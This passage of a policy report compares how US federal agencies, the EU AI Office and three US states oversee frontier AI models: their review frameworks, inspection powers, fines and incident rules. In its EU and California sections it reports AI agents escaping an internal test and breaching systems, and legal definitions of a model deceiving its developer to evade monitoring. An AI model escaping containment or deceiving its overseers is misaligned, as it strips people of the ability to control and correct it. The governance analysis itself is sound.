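OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a partly comparable case. OpenAI showed the government what the new models could do before launching them on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, it released them first to a "small group of trusted partners" and told officials who the partners were. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI's announcement without naming the company, and mentions no export-control letter in this case.

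OpenAI was reluctant to make this permanent. It called the limited release a "short-term step" and said it was the best route to wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future launches.

OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, as Executive Order 14409 requires. But the agencies had not yet finished the framework the order called for, and two weeks earlier the government had forced OpenAI's main rival to take its best models offline. That gave OpenAI good reason to agree to a request, even if officials never mentioned a penalty. The government delayed a general release without publicly establishing that the model had crossed any threshold.

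### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that companies would meet to discuss it the next day. The official gave no details of its contents. The tests and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House did not release the framework itself, although it is unclassified.

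Reports differ on how much developers knew. Constantin wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites sources who said those companies and Meta had not seen the details before the August meeting. Both reports could be true if the draft left out important parts.

The framework's scope is also uncertain. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that it would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, Chinese open-weight models would fall outside it, and officials would have no participating developer to ask for a delay or better safeguards.

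Semafor's columnist defended some of the secrecy. He thought the reviews were mainly useful for giving the government early warning of new cyber capabilities, for both attack and defence, which it would want to keep private. Another good reason to keep the tests secret is that a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well, or badly, on them.

These reasons apply less to the framework's procedures, because publishing how long a review lasts, who takes part and how a company can contest a finding would reveal little to an attacker. Companies that officials have not briefed must decide whether to take part without knowing what they would be agreeing to. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for publication.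 The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also wrote to the White House to request publication.

Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the outcome of a review, or even disclose that one took place, CBS News reported in September. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive", but OpenAI did not have to reveal whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered frontier model. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's decision to release Astra with the company's published definition of Critical, but they have no government definition to check it against.

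Available reports suggest the framework is still unpublished. In September the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

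The reviews still affect what developers do. In September, the same office asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, so a voluntary review in Washington delayed testing by another government.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, days after the leading developers signed the White House Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

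The force coordinates policy and advises the president. It has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under its reported charter, the force will also study whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. When it began work in mid-October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Since the charter leaves a legal duty to report as a question for study, the government seems to be relying on political pressure and whatever other powers it can find to back this warning.

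Kupor wants officials to be able to verify companies' safety claims themselves. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said in an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to check compliance and take enforcement action. The Accord includes the outside auditors but not the government check. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue, and cites how financial regulators manage risk. Those regulators, however, have legal powers to examine firms, and the task force does not. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force for having no durable strategy backed by Congress.

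The Justice Department has a separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. The department announced it on 5 November to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and develop guidance on prosecutions, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force is also the department's main contact with the White House force. Its founding memorandum focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and does not set safety standards for developers.

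Within the White House force, Michael is responsible for relations with developers and for how they report incidents. When asked in the October interview whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were. He compared them to earlier limits on exporting encryption and on foreigners' use of certain technologies. He also mentioned Justice Department enforcement as one of many other tools. He said the public could count on Trump "to act with urgency should there ever be a real issue".

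Michael did not define what counts as a real issue. His comments suggest that a developer's willingness to cooperate may matter as much as the danger of its model, since he presented the June controls as a response to Anthropic's refusal. He also works for the department in dispute with Anthropic, and he ruled out discussing the company's return to the Pentagon. A developer that disagreed with officials about a test result would have to consider that it might receive another letter. Anthropic has since proposed that the government ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

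## What can the European Commission inspect and order?

Unlike the US government, which had to stretch an export law to take Anthropic's models offline, the European Union has a law written for frontier models. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as the European Commission explains. The Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office.

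The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information and access to models, request that models be withdrawn, and fine developers. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the act, developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

### Which models pose a systemic risk?

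The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, lists two ways a model can enter this category. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. The Commission can also designate a model that was trained with less computing but has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as its test results, its number of users and the tools it can use.

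A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that a model will cross it, so the Commission may hear about a model while it is still in training. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. That argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decides whether to accept the argument and must publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

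Computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review".

*Article 55* gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it
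- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattacks

The article contains no score or level of danger at which a model becomes unacceptable.

### From an alert to a recall

An inquiry can begin with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) shows that a simple majority of the members must agree. The alert must give facts and reasons, but it doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the article gives the developer no right of reply at this stage. The Commission can also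 act without an alert.

The Commission will normally start by asking questions. *Article 91* lets it request the documents that the act requires a developer to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for misleading answers. A developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. The Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

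If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member state representatives. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it has not asked for documents first. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

The article mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), also let it ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can have the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do, which would help keep the developer from learning the tests and training its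 next model to pass them. The developer can object that an appointed expert doesn't meet the act's criteria, but it can't choose a different one.

On paper, the Commission is in a stronger position than the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' consent. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses it for the refusal alone.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from sale, or recall it. To request risk reduction, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, but for a withdrawal or recall, the measure need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still want an evaluation before taking such a drastic step, because it would have to defend its decision in court.

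The developer can avoid a request by offering commitments to address the risk. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and close the matter. Published rules would govern them, unlike the promises Anthropic made to the US Commerce Department in June. The Commission can reopen proceedings if a developer breaks its commitments, and must take the commitments into account when setting a fine.

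Under the July regulation, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Commission sees a likely breach of the act, it can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. None of the articles described above mentions this power, so a developer could argue in court that the Commission gave itself authority that the EU's legislators had not granted. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order among the grounds for a fine. This emergency power is therefore the least certain of the Commission's tools, although it is the most similar to what the US did in June.

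### How large can a fine be?

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that, intentionally or through negligence, breaks the act's rules, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, withholds access to a model, or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

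The cap is €15 million for developers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger ones. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion can therefore be fined up to €600 million. A small developer can face a proportionally heavier fine, since €15 million is 7.5% of a turnover of €200 million.

These are maximums, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted when it sets a fine. Before imposing one, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. It can also see the Commission's file, though some parts are open only to the developer's outside lawyers and experts. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal step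 in the investigation restarts the five-year period, up to ten years in total.

A model would not automatically go offline if its developer refused to withdraw it. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments, which would add up for as long as the developer refused, but it sets no rate for them. A developer might decide that keeping a profitable model on sale was worth the fine, though it would risk further fines and damage to its relations with a market of about 450 million people.

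### The code of practice

Article 55 is so general that developers needed more detailed guidance. The EU published that guidance, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on 10 July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, is for developers of models with systemic risk. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to meet the duties in Article 55 either way. Under *Article 55*, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

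Each signatory writes a safety framework, much as OpenAI and Anthropic already did, and gives it to the AI Office. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers, mainly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It then decides which tiers are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might weaken. If the risk isn't acceptable, the signatory should not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

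The developer explains its release decision in a model report, which covers the tests, the safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 working days later if the developer is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. The code therefore lets the Commission check a release decision but doesn't guarantee it any time to do so before release. Executive Order 14409 offers American officials up to 30 days before release.

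Signatories also have to let qualified independent evaluators test their models, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full procedure. The second is for a developer that has looked for a qualified evaluator early enough, including through a public call, and found none. That developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The first exception could become the larger gap, because developers release many incremental upgrades and are the first to judge whether each is as safe as the last. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shows why it isn't always right to assume that a newer version is as safe.

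The code sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates and a final report.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

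### Does the developer still set the measure?

The code names the risks, but a signatory chooses the risk tiers, most of the tests and the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without requiring companies to choose in a particular way.

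That would help outsiders compare developers, but a developer could still openly choose a lenient threshold. Under the act, the Commission can already challenge that choice. It can run its own evaluation and request safeguards if the result raises serious concern, even if the model has stayed within the developer's limits. This is the main difference from the Seoul commitments, under which nobody could overrule the developer's judgement. But the Commission has not published its own threshold, so a developer can't know in advance what result would lead to a request.

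The Commission has begun to influence how models are tested. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that it had sent developers guidance on how outside evaluations should work, along with its first requests for information (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She has also described outside testing of highly capable models as an obligation under the act, but Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing without specifying who has to do it. A company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, could argue that testing by its own staff is enough. The Commission's best answer would be that state-of-the-art evaluation now includes independent testing.

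### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen said about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 others had to answer questions about copyright and training data. She told dpa (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026) that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

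The documents were titled "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion about whether companies had to reply. According to Mondaq, companies can decline to answer a "simple" request when the AI Office is supervising certain AI systems built on top of models. Article 91, which covers the models themselves, does not distinguish simple requests from binding ones. It states that the developer "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine if the developer doesn't. Dpa also described the requests as binding.

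On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's breaches. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that it sent them in early November, while Bloomberg's sources said October. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said both companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had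 learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A five-day reporting deadline starts only when the company finds out about an incident, so it is little use in such cases.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of that statement, the Commission had not announced an evaluation, a requested measure or a fine against either company, although news reports had called the matter an investigation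 since October.

### Does the act cover a model that is still being tested?

Formal proceedings would raise the difficult legal question of whether the AI Act covers the Hugging Face breach, which happened during an internal test. The act exempts research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were contesting how far the act reaches.

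According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model got out of the test and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This rule is workable for punishing a company after an accident but less useful for preventing one, because on this reading the developer has no duty to contain the model until containment has failed.

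Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This fits the text of Article 55 better, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. It would also let the Commission ask about precautions before anything goes wrong. But the argument is hard to reconcile with an exemption that also covers development.

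OpenAI's case may be easier for the Commission than one involving only unreleased models. OpenAI had already released one of the models in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, to selected partners, so it can't easily describe everything involved as unreleased research. However, the breach took place in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines, and OpenAI could argue that the power to fine isn't retroactive.

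### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

The AI Office has about 145 employees, but the unit that oversees the most capable models had only 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other reports put the unit at 35 or 37 people. AP reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which may be another count of the same team.

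If the unit has 36 people, it has fewer than four for each of the roughly ten companies that received the safety questions. OpenAI alone released four models in September 2026. The staff would have to read model reports, follow up on incidents, run evaluations and prepare cases that could withstand court challenges from some of the world's richest companies.

The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimated that the work would probably need more than 150 people, Dagens PS reported. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Hiring has been slow, largely because EU salaries can't compete with those at AI companies. The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelas povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Matthieu Delescluse, its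 head since January, is an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. By October, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that the AI Office has built the structures and skills it needs. The office prefers to use a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal discussion in which it gets developers to improve their practices, and it may use formal powers if that isn't enough. Virkkunen has said that the EU has sufficient tools, and cited the scientific panel's help. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who might report incidents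 that a company has not.

This is a partial answer. Outside experts can run tests, and dialogue is cheaper than litigation, but dialogue works best when a developer believes that formal action could follow, and only officials can take that action. Virkkunen has said that evaluating the most advanced models is getting harder and requires great expertise and enough time. With limited staff, the Commission must also choose which risks to focus on. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned it not to spend all its effort on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

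### Has the Commission seen the strongest American models?

There is no public confirmation that it has. In September the Commission said it was building secure environments to test advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission would not discuss particular models. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has since proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which would inform officials much earlier than a report on the day of release.

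American policy could turn any demand for access into a political dispute. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on US commercial interests. If the White House asked developers to withhold models from the Commission, as it did with AISI, a developer that sold the model in Europe would risk a fine if it agreed. The Commission would struggle to claim a right to inspect a model that wasn't offered in the EU, such as Mythos 5.1.

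## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI safety, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its main duties begin a year later.

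All three states require developers to publish safety rules and follow them. None of them sets a level of danger at which a model has to stay off the market, or gives officials the European Commission's powers to test a model or request its withdrawal.

### Three versions of one law

New York and Illinois copied much of California's wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states.

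California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Biden's executive order. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds.

They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

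A large developer must publish a safety framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, and its use of outside evaluators. The framework must also cover risks from models used inside the company. With each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can redact trade secrets and security details. Roughly every three months, it sends state officials a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Materially false or misleading statements about these risks are illegal, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

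The main differences are in reporting, auditing and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
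| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

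Under the amended act on the New York State Senate's website, New York's new office, unlike California's, can write rules that add reporting and publication duties. The act also forbids a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current "disclosure statement". This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

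Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own framework, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may redact the final report before sending it to the state and publishing it.

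Employees are another source of information. All three states give whistleblowers some protection, and California and Illinois forbid developers to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's act. But the new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces California's narrow definition to late amendments.

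Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just big enough to count as a large developer, and far less for the leading companies. The EU's maximum fine for a company of about that size is 3% of annual revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more.

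### When a developer's own test crosses a threshold

Suppose a large developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. That capability crosses a threshold in the company's framework.

In California, the developer has not broken the law by building the model. It doesn't have to report the result as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. The required next steps depend mostly on the developer's own framework. If the framework commits the company to keep such a model off the market until certain safeguards pass their tests, releasing it without them is a violation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the framework leaves the decision to management's judgement, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework largely does, management can lawfully release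 the model once it decides the safeguards are good enough.

The developer would have to publish a summary of the result by the day it released the model. If it used the model only internally, the Office of Emergency Services might learn of the result from a confidential summary, but the public might never learn of it.

The developer could also change its framework. California allows developers 30 days to publish a material change and their reasons for it, so a developer might raise its threshold and release the model before disclosing the change. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on the day of release, but the act does not settle this.

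New York would treat the case nearly the same way. Its act requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which may make a vague framework harder to write. From 2028, Illinois would add an auditor who could read the full test results and report that the developer had ignored its own threshold. But the audit happens once a year, so customers might have been using the model for months before it took place. And if the developer set a lenient threshold in its framework and followed it, the auditor could find full compliance.

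None of these laws makes a bad test result an offence or lets officials delay a model's release. They make a developer's own promises legally binding, which may encourage companies to promise less, as deception law may. A company can also put its ambitious promises in one document and its legal duties in another. OpenAI could do this because it has a separate framework for Californian and European law. The ban on misleading statements limits this tactic because it covers what a developer says, in any document, about managing catastrophic risk.

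### What the legislatures dropped

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, first introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers to undergo independent audits and to be able to shut down models under their control. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress had also intervened. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of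 security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of the bill's scope, but it doesn't explain why developers of the largest models shouldn't be required to have a way to turn them off.

Newsom then turned to a group of academics and other experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group's report, recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks and that others check their claims, an approach called "trust but verify". Wiener used the group's work in SB 53. According to a California State Assembly staff analysis, one version of the bill included yearly audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, delayed so that the new auditing industry could grow. That version had already replaced SB 1047's shutdown duty with a duty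 to disclose.

The final act also omits the audits and requires a developer only to describe its approach to using third parties. Another California State Assembly analysis records that late amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

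Anthropic supported SB 53. It would have preferred a federal law, but argued that AI development would continue while Washington tried to agree on one, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The company also liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of prescribing technical methods.

New York's law changed even more. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). Critical harm meant 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. MultiState describes the ban as covering only models that the developer itself judged too risky. Willkie's account has no such limit, and on that reading the state could have challenged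 a release even if the developer thought the model was safe.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole act with a text modelled on California's and removed the ban on risky releases.

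Under the original RAISE Act, the developer in the biological weapons example could have faced a lawsuit over the release itself, even if its framework allowed it. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that supporters saw the bill as a necessary guardrail, while critics warned that it could slow innovation and fracture national policy. Hochul had a point about specificity, since no agreed test result separates a reasonable risk from an unreasonable one. The final law is clearer for developers, mainly because they write the standard themselves. But courts apply reasonableness standards to other dangerous products without a numerical threshold, and a developer that expected to defend its decision in court would have had a reason to test more carefully.

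CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that in other states too, the stricter bills failed and those close to existing industry practice passed. Illinois is a partial exception because it restored the audits California had dropped.

### California returns to audits

California returned to outside checks in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems and models comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

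The CBS article describes only a framework and a register, although its headline says the laws require audits. These would make it easier to find a credible auditor and harder for an unqualified firm to pose as one, but would not by themselves oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to hire an auditor. Illinois still has the clearest audit requirement for frontier developers.

It is also unclear what a developer would gain from an audit under SB 813. The original 2025 bill would have let California's attorney general approve private certifiers, and developers they certified would have had a defence against some lawsuits over harm. That would have been a strong incentive to take part, but it could have left victims without compensation when a certifier made a mistake. Reports of the signing mention neither the defence nor who will approve auditors for the register.

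### The first year of SB 53

The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services has until 1 January 2027 to publish its first summary, which will be anonymised. By the same date, the attorney general must summarise whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies the act covers. Enforcement would be easier to see, because the attorney general must sue to collect a penalty, but no such lawsuit appears in the available coverage.

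The breach at Hugging Face was the first big test of the incident rules. Pho reported in September that the state said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold. The act's definitions explain why. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

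That last category comes closest to covering the breach. It exempts tests designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exemption might not have applied. The state would still have needed evidence of deception and of a greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so a repeat of the breach in 2027 would probably fall outside their laws too, and their shorter deadlines wouldn't change that. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

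The EU's code of practice, by comparison, has signatories report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody was hurt. California's narrower rule spares the Office of Emergency Services many minor reports. But it means officials may learn of a dangerous pattern only after it has caused a disaster, although the legislature wrote in the act that reporting should inform them of "ongoing and emerging risks".

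Researchers who studied the law in late 2026 mostly defended the approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. They describe SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later. They call the act a critical first step but say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that automates AI research, a danger the act's definition of catastrophic risk does not name.

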